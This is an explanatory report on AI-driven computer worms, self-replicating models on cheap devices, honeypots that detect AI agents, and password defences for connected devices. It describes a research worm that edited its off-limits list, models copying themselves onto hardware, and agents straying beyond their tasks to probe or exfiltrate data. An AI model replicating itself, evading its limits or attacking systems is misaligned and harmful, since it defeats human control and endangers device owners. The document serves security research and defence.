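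On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The paper reports that it took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

About a third of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded (337 of 996, adding up the paper's results for each machine). One web server withstood 53 of 54 attempts. When the worm found the right weakness but still failed, the cause was usually a mistake in the attack code it wrote. It made up for these failures by trying again, since each new copy could attack machines that had resisted earlier copies.

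An older worm can't use a flaw its designer didn't know about. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The AI worm received published information about these flaws during the experiment and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

### How often passwords were the way in

On seven of the 33 machines, the planted vulnerability was a default, weak or reused password. These machines account for 83 of the 337 takeovers, about 25%. Including a camera with a built-in key raises the total to 93, or 28%. The count excludes three machines for which the researchers supplied a working login.

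These shares mostly reflect how the researchers built the network, so they don't predict how often a worm would use passwords elsewhere. Seven of 33 machines is 21%, and a network with more weak passwords would have produced a higher share.

The four connected devices were easier to take over than the rest of the network:

| Simulated device | Planted way in | Attempts | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
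| Printer | Default password | 22 | 14 |
| Smart-home gateway | Faulty login check | 18 | 13 |
| Industrial sensor | No check on what a user may do | 18 | 13 |
| Camera | Built-in key | 33 | 10 |

The worm compromised these machines in 55% of attempts overall, compared with 32% for the other 29 machines. To take full control of the printer, the worm needed a second weakness as well as the default password.

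In one run, the researchers mistakenly included a file with the administrator passwords for the whole network. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy but one they missed, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. They left this run out of their main results.

### Why the worm was slow

The AI worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The AI worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target and made only nine or ten attempts a day per network across the 15 runs.

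The researchers supplied computing power from a shared pool so that they could run 15 experiments at once. They acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one suitable computer.

The model needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. A camera or printer can't run it, so copies of the worm on these devices sent their requests to a more powerful machine. In a separate test, the worm set up its own working model on a machine with that kind of processor in 22 of 32 attempts. A worm of this kind could therefore infect cameras, but it would depend on finding expensive computers elsewhere.

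### What the researchers held back

Guan and colleagues omitted much of the worm's design from the paper, including most of the tools it used. They gave the worm no means of hiding and restricted the code to their team. They informed the Canadian government before publishing, and are working with the University of Toronto on a way for approved researchers to request access.

Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the experiment, although the researchers checked the worm's own records by inspecting the machines independently. That check mattered because the worm sometimes changed its own code. Several times it edited the researchers' list of off-limits machines. It stayed on the test network because of controls it couldn't reach, which ran outside the simulated machines.

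### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

A worm wouldn't need expensive computers if its AI model could run on the devices it infects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how close that is to being possible. Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported the results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their forecast concerns small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

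A nine-billion-parameter model got AI software running on eight of nine types of cheap hardware. This shows that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar devices, but not that it can break into them.

The company also split a larger model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for it. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 21 minutes.

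In another experiment, the researchers started a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Its task was to reach the others and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, to complete every step. Smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

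Small models did better at the setup task when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026, if the models keep improving at their historical rate. They think small self-copying models may be possible soon after that. The forecast, which has a few weeks left, would come true if a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the whole chain in the same simplified test.

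Even that result wouldn't show that such a model could spread through real homes. The forecast also assumes that a trend will continue, and small models could improve more slowly at long chains of steps than at single steps. But Palisade's figures show that success on a whole chain can rise very quickly once models can do most of the steps.

### Objections and replies

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the criticism that the controlling model did not run on the devices.

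The researchers had conceded much of this. They describe their tests as simplified and the results as an upper bound, and they wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's points refute the claim that Anthropic demonstrated a self-sustaining worm on household devices, but they are weaker against the forecast of what small models will soon be able to do. The missing login matters most for passwords, because the experiment did not test whether the worm could get past one.

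Critics had raised a similar objection to Palisade's experiment. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who said such test environments were like "soft jelly" compared with a monitored company network. Guan and colleagues accept that their network had no antivirus software or other active defences, and that any machine could reach any other. They wanted to test whether the model could work out attacks. They argue that better models and hiding techniques could make a future worm harder to stop.

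How common weak machines are may matter even more than the lack of defenders. Every machine in the test network had a weakness, whereas NICT found a guessable login at about one in 8,500 Japanese addresses. At that rate, a worm that spends hours on each target would waste nearly all its time unless a simple program first picked out the weak ones. Mirai's method is much better suited to finding them.

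Another difficulty is the size of the download. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a cheap home computer, and its file was 768 megabytes. At the same ratio, a model with 26 billion parameters would be about 20 gigabytes and take nearly an hour to download at 50 megabits per second. A company that monitors its network could notice such a transfer, but few households would. Smaller models download faster but make more mistakes. When Saxton gave the one-billion-parameter model control of three household devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

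Slow hardware limits how fast the worm spreads but doesn't necessarily stop it. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days, and argue that the worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central control point. If 100 devices were infected and the number doubled every four days, there would be about 100,000 after 40 days if nobody intervened, roughly as many as Dyn listed in the 2016 attack. Defenders would have much more time to respond than they had with Mirai.

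### What experts expected of AI-enabled worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), study a different kind of worm, one that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. Their main examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017 and which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Such worms need what the study calls "elite exploits", attacks on flaws in widely used software that give an intruder extensive control without any action by the user.

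Between July 2025 and January 2026, the study surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. It asked them to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

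Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level hackers are. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the figures as rough orders of magnitude. The estimates also assume that AI reaches this level, so they don't give the probability that it will. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at developing exploits.

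According to the survey, developing the exploit is the main obstacle to a worm. A worm that logs in with a known password doesn't face that obstacle, as Mirai showed, so the survey can't be used to estimate the danger from weak passwords. However, a worm confined to cameras and routers would have less valuable data to destroy than one that reached company computers.

### What a worm still needs from a password

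A fixed program works only on the kinds of device its author prepared for. The hardware tests suggest that an AI-directed worm could handle a device it was not programmed for, so owners of unusual cameras can rely less on attackers overlooking their model. If a camera's factory password is in a public manual, a worm might find and use it without anyone adding the model to a list of targets.

An AI program that spreads between devices still needs a way into each one. Guan and colleagues planted one on every machine, and Anthropic's researchers left their machines without a login. Neither experiment showed a model getting into a device that had no other weakness and was protected by a long, random password the model hadn't found somewhere. Reasoning ability doesn't help much with guessing such a password, because it has no pattern to work out.

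Reused passwords are a bigger concern. The researchers set up several machines with shared credentials, and the worm took over one with a password it had found on another. A household that uses one strong password for all its devices runs the same risk.

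## How much AI adds to the exposure

Whatever tools an attacker has, a break-in through a password needs a device that outsiders can reach and a credential that the device accepts. The number of devices compromised this way in a year is therefore roughly a product of three factors:

exposed devices × share with a known or guessable credential × chance that someone tries that credential within the year

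In the short run, AI barely changes the first two factors, because they depend mostly on the devices already installed. One exception is a built-in credential that nobody has extracted yet. If AI helps someone find it in the product's software, every unit of that product immediately counts toward the second factor.

Otherwise, AI can raise the number of compromised devices over the next year or two only through the third factor, the chance that someone tries to break in.

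### When more attempts stop mattering

Call an attempt suitable if it reaches a device's login with a credential the device accepts. If a device meets on average m suitable attempts a year, and they arrive independently of each other, the chance that it meets none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). The values of m below are an illustration, not measurements:

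| Suitable attempts a year (m) | Chance of at least one | Chance after a tenfold rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At m = 10, attackers already get into practically every device, so ten times as many attempts may change which botnet controls a given camera but would compromise few additional devices.

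A device with a well-known universal default is probably in that position. Thorman's decoy recorded login attempts at a rate of about two million a year, so m would be about 10 if one attempt in 200,000 used the right credential, and 0.1 if only one in 20 million did. A rate that low is plausible for a default printed only in the manual of a recorder that sold a few thousand units, or for a leaked password to a single firewall.

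Suppose a million exposed devices accept a known credential, of which 900,000 are common models with m = 10 and 100,000 are rare ones with m = 0.1. Attackers would compromise about 909,000 of them in a year. With ten times as many attempts, they would compromise about 963,000, or 6% more. If half of the million were rare models, the same increase in attempts would raise the total by 49%, from about 548,000 to 816,000.

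So the answer depends heavily on how many exposed devices are rare, which nobody has measured. The average number of attempts per device can't replace that figure. In the half-and-half example, the average device receives about five suitable attempts a year. The formula gives a 99% chance of a break-in for five attempts, but attackers break into only 55% of the devices.

Real attempts also come in bursts, as CameraSwarm's rounds of guessing did. For the same average number of attempts, bursts leave more devices untouched than the formula predicts.

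### Rare devices and unused leaks

Attackers make few attempts on a rare device because someone has to learn that the model exists, find its default password and adapt a program to its login page. If an obscure recorder had 300 exposed units, they would be worth $114 in total at 38 cents each, the amount one South Korean suspect earned per hacked camera. That is less than a programmer charges for a day. If an AI model does the same work in minutes, the 300 recorders become worth hacking.

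Mirai's operators seem to have gained little from longer password lists, which fits the example in which nine devices in ten are common. But that was in 2016, when adding an unfamiliar device still took a person's time and operators had plenty of easy targets to attack first.

Leaked credentials are different because they stop working once the owner changes the password. Suppose a criminal with a huge file of stolen firewall logins would use any particular one about once a year, and the owner changes the password after a month. The criminal has about an 8% chance of using the login in time, or 57% if AI makes the criminal ten times faster. AI would save time in choosing which organisations to target, since testing the logins was already automatic.

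### What changes after the login

The three factors count compromised devices, and the same device can do very different amounts of harm. The FortiGate intruder held more than 600 firewalls. If one person has time to study six of the networks behind them, and AI raises that to 60, the number of compromised firewalls is the same but ten times as many organisations are in serious trouble. (The 6 and the 60 are invented.)

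Watching the footage is a similar bottleneck, which the Russian service avoids with image-recognition software. A hundred cameras record 2,400 hours of video a day, and 300 people would need a full working day to watch it at normal speed.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide some direct evidence of what attackers use AI for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking with its Claude models. About two-thirds of the account holders used the models to write malware, and 55.9% used them to collect data from compromised systems. Only 54 (6.5%) used them to move from one machine to another inside a network.

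AI therefore seems to have helped much more with gathering files than with reaching the network behind a device. That may be changing, as requests for help finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% in the second half of the period, and requests for help sending stolen data out automatically rose by 6.2%.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, which adds up the person's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying an account looks, not whether anyone got hacked. The sample contains only people who used one company's models, got caught, and left enough detail to analyse.

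Password reuse attacks, which try stolen logins, were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. By contrast, the 54 users who moved through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone.

### The number of people able to try

AI could also raise the number of attackers. Halstead and Righetti treat this separately in their model of worm damage, which splits the risk into how capable attackers are, how willing they are and how much damage follows. Willing attackers don't seem to be scarce. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. These releases became rarer mostly because better security made such worms harder to write.

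For default passwords, though, the skill barrier fell when Mirai's code became public. AI adds attackers who couldn't run even a copy of Mirai, and attackers who could get past the login but didn't know what to do next. The second group probably matters more, since the first mostly adds attempts on devices that were already compromised.

### Counting AI agents among the attackers

To measure how many attackers are AI agents, Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers for the research group Palisade and hid instructions in the text that a visitor would see. An ordinary attack program ignores these instructions, but an AI agent may follow them. A curious person may follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, which is faster than a person can read and type.

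The decoys, on ten internet addresses, recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months. Eight of these, or about one in a million, appeared to come from AI agents. At least one of the eight probably came from a human, because the pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds. *Hunting for AI hackers LLM agent honeypot*, an earlier progress report on the project, found no meaningful difference between the kinds of attack that agents and other visitors carried out.

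By December 2025, the public page of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 possible agents and three that passed both tests. Roughly the last eight million interactions added only six possible agents, and their share did not grow during 2025. With numbers this small, the share could have doubled or halved by chance.

These counts underestimate AI's role, possibly by a lot. The busiest address made 156,368 attempts, while the 14 attempts that may have come from agents were spread across seven addresses, with one to four each. Counting attempts therefore makes agents look much rarer than counting attackers would. The method also detects only autonomous agents, so a botnet program written by an AI model, such as TuxBot, would look like any other program. And the decoys were servers, so the counts don't show who is trying to get into cameras.

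The method is also getting weaker. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train and build agents to reject planted instructions. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. In one test the paper cites, an AI hacking agent identified publicly available decoy software 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and 19% of the time without them.

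In *Ghost Without Shell*, a newer decoy study, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran eleven decoys for 15 days and recorded 177,622 sessions in which the visitor had logged in. In 99.23% of them, the visitor never opened a shell for typing commands. Such visitors are presumably programs that deliver a prepared instruction and leave. The study doesn't count AI agents, which can work that way too, but it shows that decoys that rely on a long conversation to judge an attacker miss nearly every visitor.

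### Attack volume since 2024

If AI had sharply increased attacks on connected devices, the total volume of attacks might show it. But most of the available figures measure something other than total volume, and the data from the Japanese sensors and the homes Bitdefender monitors have the weaknesses described earlier.

Amazon's network of decoys recorded the steepest rise. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit weaknesses in AI software went from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These attempts targeted AI software, but they were not necessarily carried out by AI. Many organisations have only recently installed such software, so attackers would have begun targeting it more whether or not they used AI.

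On the same decoys, the median time before a new decoy received an attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. This makes no difference to a device exposed for a whole year, because the first attempt comes on day one either way, but it matters for a login that is open only briefly. If connected devices met attempts at the same steady rates, a router whose settings page is exposed for one hour during setup would have had a 3.5% chance of meeting an attempt in 2024 and a 32% chance in 2026.

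One visitor to these decoys was clearly an AI agent. It carried out 94 operations in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, and tried five ways of copying out the fake data, switching to another when one failed. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that it worked almost without human help. Amazon's security team says such attacks still depend on leaked credentials and configuration mistakes.

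Attacks on other decoys did not climb steadily. TXOne (2026), which sells security products for industrial equipment, reports that sessions on its decoys peaked in May 2026 and that three other measures of attacks peaked in March. Only 15% of the 589 flaws that attackers tried dated from 2025 or 2026, and one, involving a default setting on network equipment, was 27 years old. Attackers kept guessing device passwords as usual. They also aimed a new cluster of guesses at computers that help run the Solana cryptocurrency network, so they do extend their lists when a target is valuable enough.

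Most successful break-ins do not appear to start with passwords. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that credential abuse accounted for 13% and was no longer the most common way in. But Verizon covers incidents at organisations, so hacked home cameras would seldom appear in its data. The data also end in October 2025, almost a year before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British and American agencies describe.

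### Is the effect large?

AWS argues that AI lets unskilled attackers do more. Its best evidence is that the FortiGate intruder had modest skill, yet the server held custom tools whose number and variety would normally have suggested a well-funded development team.

On this view, weak passwords had long let criminals into more networks than they had the labour to use, and AI now supplies that labour. The results from the banned accounts fit this view, since a person's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Michael Morgenstern of DayBlink Consulting made the same point in Sabin (2026), *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, saying that the attacks are old but one person can now run them at scale.

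The weakness is still that there is no good comparison with a campaign run without AI. CameraSwarm is an imperfect match because its operator was more skilled and did not go beyond the cameras.

Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, had investigated AI agents that strayed beyond their tasks and probed websites, including government ones. He told Sabin that the hacks were "quite rudimentary". The weaknesses were of kinds that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent. Sabin concludes that the way companies defend their networks doesn't change.

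This position is stronger than it may sound. Nobody has published a case in which an AI agent entered an updated connected device that had a long, unique and unleaked password. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, followed several campaigns by autonomous agents and found them using standard tools. theCUBE Research, summarising the Verizon report, says that fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques. (Anthropic supplied some of its results on banned accounts to Verizon, so this may not be independent of them.)

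Still, that argument concerns the kind of attack, not the amount. Defenders have known about default passwords for decades, and hundreds of thousands of exposed devices probably still accept one. An old remedy doesn't protect an owner who hasn't applied it and has so far been lucky. Cable was speaking about websites, and found it "quite concerning" that agents were doing this at all.

Guan and colleagues expect a bigger change. Closing a fixed set of holes was enough to stop every earlier worm, but a worm that works out an attack for each target isn't limited to a fixed set. Attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack, which was expensive, and hitting many targets with the methods already built into the program. An adaptive worm does both, and because it runs on computers it has taken over, each additional victim costs its author nothing.

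Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that botnets behave identically on every device they infect, so a single update or detection rule can stop them everywhere. Defenders would lose that advantage against AI agents that vary their behaviour.

In terms of the model, only this view predicts a large rise in attempts on rare devices, where there is room for an increase. The laboratory results support it only in part. When the planted weakness was a credential, the worm recognised it in 81% of cases, but its success rate in using credentials was somewhere between 34% and 49%, among the lowest of any category. Guan and colleagues call such attacks "hit-or-miss", because they often depended on whether the worm had already collected the right login from another machine. They expect better AI models to write more reliable attack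 code, but that would not supply a missing login.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The researchers chose their planted weaknesses from standard public catalogues, so even the adaptive worm succeeded only against kinds of weakness that Cable would recognise. The worm does make it riskier to fix only the common weaknesses and leave the obscure ones. The views differ mainly on whether a program that now needs hours per target will soon be fast and cheap enough to use against every obscure recorder on the internet.

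So far, AI has probably helped attackers mainly with what they do after they get into a device, and the number of devices they enter by password has probably changed little. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and the autumn's warnings could overturn it if they turn out to involve many devices.

### What data would separate these views

The most useful experiment would be to run decoys that imitate devices of different rarity. One could accept a famous default password, another the default password of an obscure recorder, and a third a unique password that the researchers had deliberately leaked. If adaptive programs are spreading, login attempts suited to the obscure recorder should rise much faster than those on the famous device. If AI only speeds up old routines, the obscure recorder should still get few such attempts, while the leaked password should be used sooner. The decoys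 would need to run for years, and a series that had started before 2024 would be more useful than one started now.

Japan could do something similar without decoys. NICT already identifies the models of many devices it logs in to, and its sensors detect infected devices. A growing share of uncommon models among them would suggest that m is rising where it used to be low.

To test the claim about unskilled attackers, investigators would have to record in what share of firewall break-ins the intruder went on to the network behind. If that share rose while the number of compromised firewalls held steady, it would be good evidence for AWS's view.

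Better counts of agents may soon be possible. Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that require a piece of writing, such as a note explaining a change, before releasing fake credentials. The researchers infer the model from how it writes, so the method doesn't depend on an agent obeying a planted instruction. It identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, it identified which of four possible software systems surrounded the model in 92% of runs. The writing still gave useful clues when the researchers told agents to give a false name. So far they have tested the method on their own agents, so it hasn't produced a count of real attackers.

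Mittelsteadt and colleagues want organisations that already run decoys to start recording agent activity, because policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the size of the threat. But counting agents will still miss people who use AI without sending agents to the decoys. In one case, Sophos could document AI use only because the attacker's development software was still on a device Sophos could examine. Counts of break-ins by type of device and password would show a change whether or not anyone could prove that AI caused it.

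## Defences that work whatever tools the attacker has

The basic defences either keep attackers from reaching a login or make their attempts fail, and better tools do little to get around them. The intruder who used AI against FortiGate firewalls usually gave up on networks that had these defences.

### How many guesses a password survives

A universal default falls to one guess, so neither speed nor skill makes any difference.

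Now suppose a factory gives each unit its own password of eight characters, drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits. There are 36⁸ possible passwords, about 2.8 trillion. The chance that an attacker finds the right one within a year depends on how fast the login accepts guesses:

| Guesses | Guesses in a year | Chance of success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One a second | 31.5 million | about 1 in 89,000 |
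| A thousand a second | 31.5 billion | about 1 in 89 |
| Five an hour | 43,800 | about 1 in 64 million |

The middle row shows an attacker guessing a thousand times faster, which is more than most cameras could handle. A 1 in 89 chance of a password being guessed within a year is too high when a maker has sold a million units. Limiting login attempts to five an hour lowers that chance again, however fast the attacker is. Adding four random characters also solves the problem, because an attacker making a thousand guesses a second would have about a 1 in 150 million chance of guessing a 12-character password in a year.

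According to *FortiBleed Exposes Global Credential-Spraying Operation* (Paganini, 2026), attackers in a June 2026 campaign against FortiGate firewalls tried 3,639 pairs of usernames and passwords on each of 320,777 login pages, or about 1.17 billion guesses. If every firewall had used a random eight-character password of lowercase letters and digits, the whole campaign would have had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting into even one.

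The Hacker News (2026) reports 86,644 compromised devices by 19 June. Lucky guesses can't explain that many, so the attackers must have had credentials that were common, reused or already leaked. The security company SOCRadar found that 35% of the compromised credentials belonged to generic administrator accounts and 28.3% to accounts built into Fortinet's system. SOCRadar blames owners who never renamed default accounts or changed factory credentials. But owners who kept a default username may still have changed the password, so the share of factory passwords could be much lower.

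The arithmetic holds only for passwords that a machine picks at random. If an owner chooses one of 20,000 common words and adds one of 50 recent years, there are only a million possibilities, and an attacker making one guess a second can try them all in under 12 days.

### Passwords derived from a serial number

Some makers give each unit a different password by calculating it from the serial number. The result can look as random as the one in the table, but there are no more possible passwords than serial numbers, and a six-digit serial number has only a million possible values. If the factory numbered a production run of 50,000 units in sequence, an attacker who knows roughly where the run starts needs at most 50,000 guesses, which take about 14 hours at one a second.

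The attacker also needs the formula. It may be in the device's software, so someone who buys one unit can sometimes work it out for the whole model. AI could make this easier, and it only has to be done once per model.

Many devices reveal their serial number or hardware address to anyone who connects, or have it printed on the box. If the password is derived from that identifier, an attacker who knows the rule can get it in one guess, as with a universal default, and a limit on attempts is useless. A maker can avoid this by generating each password at random, unrelated to anything else about the unit.

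### What a limit on login attempts can and can't do

A limit on login attempts makes the attacker's speed irrelevant, because the device controls how fast anyone can guess. It can also protect a mediocre password. At five tries an hour, an attacker has about a 4% chance per year of finding a password made of a word and a year. Without the limit, the attacker would be certain to find it within 12 days.

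In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues found by accident that a limit on login attempts kept Mirai off one device. They infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them to clear the malware and put them back on the open internet with their default passwords. Six were reinfected, the router in under two minutes on average and the slowest in 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, refused all logins for 30 minutes after any wrong attempt, and it stayed clean for 48 hours.

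That camera was lucky, as well as slow to allow login attempts. A program trying one of Mirai's 62 logins every half hour would have finished in 31 hours. Most likely, many infected devices were using up the permitted tries with wrong guesses. An attacker who recognised the model and tried its default login first would have needed only one try.

How the device counts login attempts also matters. If it allows five tries an hour from each internet address, a botnet of 10,000 devices gets 50,000 tries an hour. Counting tries per account prevents this but lets a stranger lock the owner out by deliberately guessing wrong. Makers can reduce that risk with a delay that grows after each failure, or by exempting logins from inside the home.

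A limit on guesses also works only when the guesses reach the device. The attackers in the June campaign captured scrambled copies of staff passwords from network traffic and tested guesses against them on their own machine, which had 45 graphics processors. At an illustrative rate of a trillion guesses a second, a password of eight random characters would last less than three seconds, and one of 16 would last about 250,000 years. Thorman cites a template policy from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that recommends at least 16 characters for work passwords. CISA also advised Fortinet's customers to check that their firewalls store administrator passwords with a method that makes each guess slow to test.

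### Credentials the attacker already has

None of this arithmetic helps against a leaked credential, because the attacker needs only one try. A household that used the same password elsewhere has to change it there too.

Setting a strong password on the settings page does not protect a device that also has a built-in credential, because an attacker can still log in with the built-in one.

### Keeping the login off the open internet

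A stranger who can't reach a device's login can't exploit its password, however weak. Blocking access to the login from the internet is the only measure an owner can take in a few minutes that helps with all four kinds of weak credential and with most software flaws. Owners can do this by turning off remote management and automatic port opening, and by not opening ports to the camera themselves.

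When one company controls the network, it can protect many devices quickly. In May 2024 the NOTICE survey counted 13,939 wall-mounted routers in Japan with a serious flaw in their settings page. A provider serving apartment blocks then stopped outsiders from reaching the page, and by June the count had fallen to 1,295, according to Eto. The tenants did not have to do anything, though the flaw itself remained.

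That last point is also the method's limit. An infected laptop on the same network can still log in, and so can malware like Kimwolf that gets behind home routers. A manufacturer's cloud relay can also let strangers in, as Dahua's did. If the owner watches a camera through an app, the weak point becomes the cloud account.

Some logins have to be reachable from the internet, such as the firewall page that staff use to connect from home. AWS recommends accepting connections to a firewall's management page only from known addresses or through a separate guarded network. Few companies can restrict the remote-access page to known addresses, because they would need the internet address of every employee's home.

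### Multi-factor authentication

Where the login must stay open, requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone or a physical key, is the best protection against someone else who knows the password.

The code itself needs a limit on attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values. Although it changes every half minute, an attacker who knows the password and tries one code a second would guess correctly, on average, in under 12 days. A limit of five tries an hour reduces the chance of a correct guess to about 4% a year.

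Intruders also get around the second proof of identity. In the June campaign, according to Paganini, they copied the files that keep a user logged in and used them to take over sessions staff had already opened. CISA therefore told customers to end all active sessions as well as change passwords. It also asked for a second proof that resists phishing, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine login page, because a person can be tricked into typing a code into a fake one.

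Multi-factor authentication does little to protect the device itself. Cloud accounts for cameras often have it, and business firewalls usually do, but the local settings page of a cheap camera or recorder generally asks only for a password. A built-in credential may also work through a login route that never asks for a second factor.

### Separating devices from the rest of the network

Putting devices on separate networks limits the damage after a break-in. If an owner puts cameras, televisions and printers on one network and computers on another, with no path between them, an intruder in the camera cannot reach the computers. Many home routers offer a guest network that does roughly this. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could spread much more easily because every machine on their test network could reach every other.

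The average home in Bitdefender's data had 22 connected devices. On a single network, that makes 231 pairs of devices that could attack one another. Splitting them into separate networks of 10 and 12 devices leaves 111 pairs. If the cheap cameras are on one network and the laptop with the family's bank details is on the other, none of those pairs includes both a camera and the laptop.

Network separation also protects devices from other computers on the network. The security system that Thorman found with a guessable password would have been much safer if ordinary staff computers had been unable to reach it.

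But the intruder can still watch the camera's picture or use the camera in a botnet. Separation also depends on the equipment that enforces it, so an intruder who guesses a firewall's weak password controls the barrier. AWS's advice to victims of the FortiGate intruder therefore includes isolating backup servers from the general network and checking that staff don't use the same password for the firewall and their main account.

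### Updates, and devices that no longer get them

An update removes a known software flaw for every attacker. It is also the only measure here for which the attacker's speed matters, because the device is exposed until the update is installed. If AI shortens the time between a flaw being published and the first attack, an owner who updates once a year is exposed for longer, while a device that checks every night is exposed for about a day. Automatic updates therefore matter more than they used to.

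A Japanese maker distributed an update for a home Wi-Fi router, and NOTICE began warning owners. Eto reports that the number of infected units seen by NICT's sensors then fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 within weeks. The effect of the update cannot be separated from that of the warnings.

Updates can remove a built-in credential or force owners to replace a default, but most don't change the owner's password. They also don't necessarily remove an attacker who already has access, as the extra accounts in CameraSwarm showed. Updates end when the maker stops supporting the product.

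Once a maker stops supporting a device, any newly published flaw in it stays open for good. The Fukuoka Prefectural Police's *サポート終了したWi-Fiルーター等のIoT機器に注意！* (2026), a leaflet about ageing routers and cameras, advises owners to check the maker's website for the end-of-support date and to consider buying a new device if it has passed. Replacing the device also removes any built-in credential, and a recent model is less likely to have a universal default password. These benefits are lost if the owner gives the new camera the old leaked password or passes the old camera to a relative. For someone who can't afford a new device, taking the old one off the internet is the next best option.

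### When the internet provider quarantines the customer

Every measure described so far depends on the device's owner or maker taking action. An internet provider can act when neither has, because it knows which customer is using an infected address. Çetin and colleagues found that more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to ordinary broadband providers.

Researchers worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers and quarantined those with infected devices. Quarantined customers saw a notice about the infection when they opened a web page, and could reach only 41 approved sites, including online banking, webmail and clean-up tools. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection, but lost that option if they were quarantined repeatedly within 30 days.

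Between November 2017 and April 2018 the researchers assigned newly infected customers at random to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to no notice for 14 days:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About three in 40 quarantined customers remained infected, compared with about 11 in 43 customers who heard nothing. A difference that large would occur by chance alone about one time in 28, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence that quarantine helps. The emails made no measurable difference.

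Three-quarters of infected devices became clean without any notice to the customer, probably because restarting or unplugging a device removes Mirai. Nobody has explained why they stayed clean. In the laboratory, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour, yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five showed an infection in the following five months.

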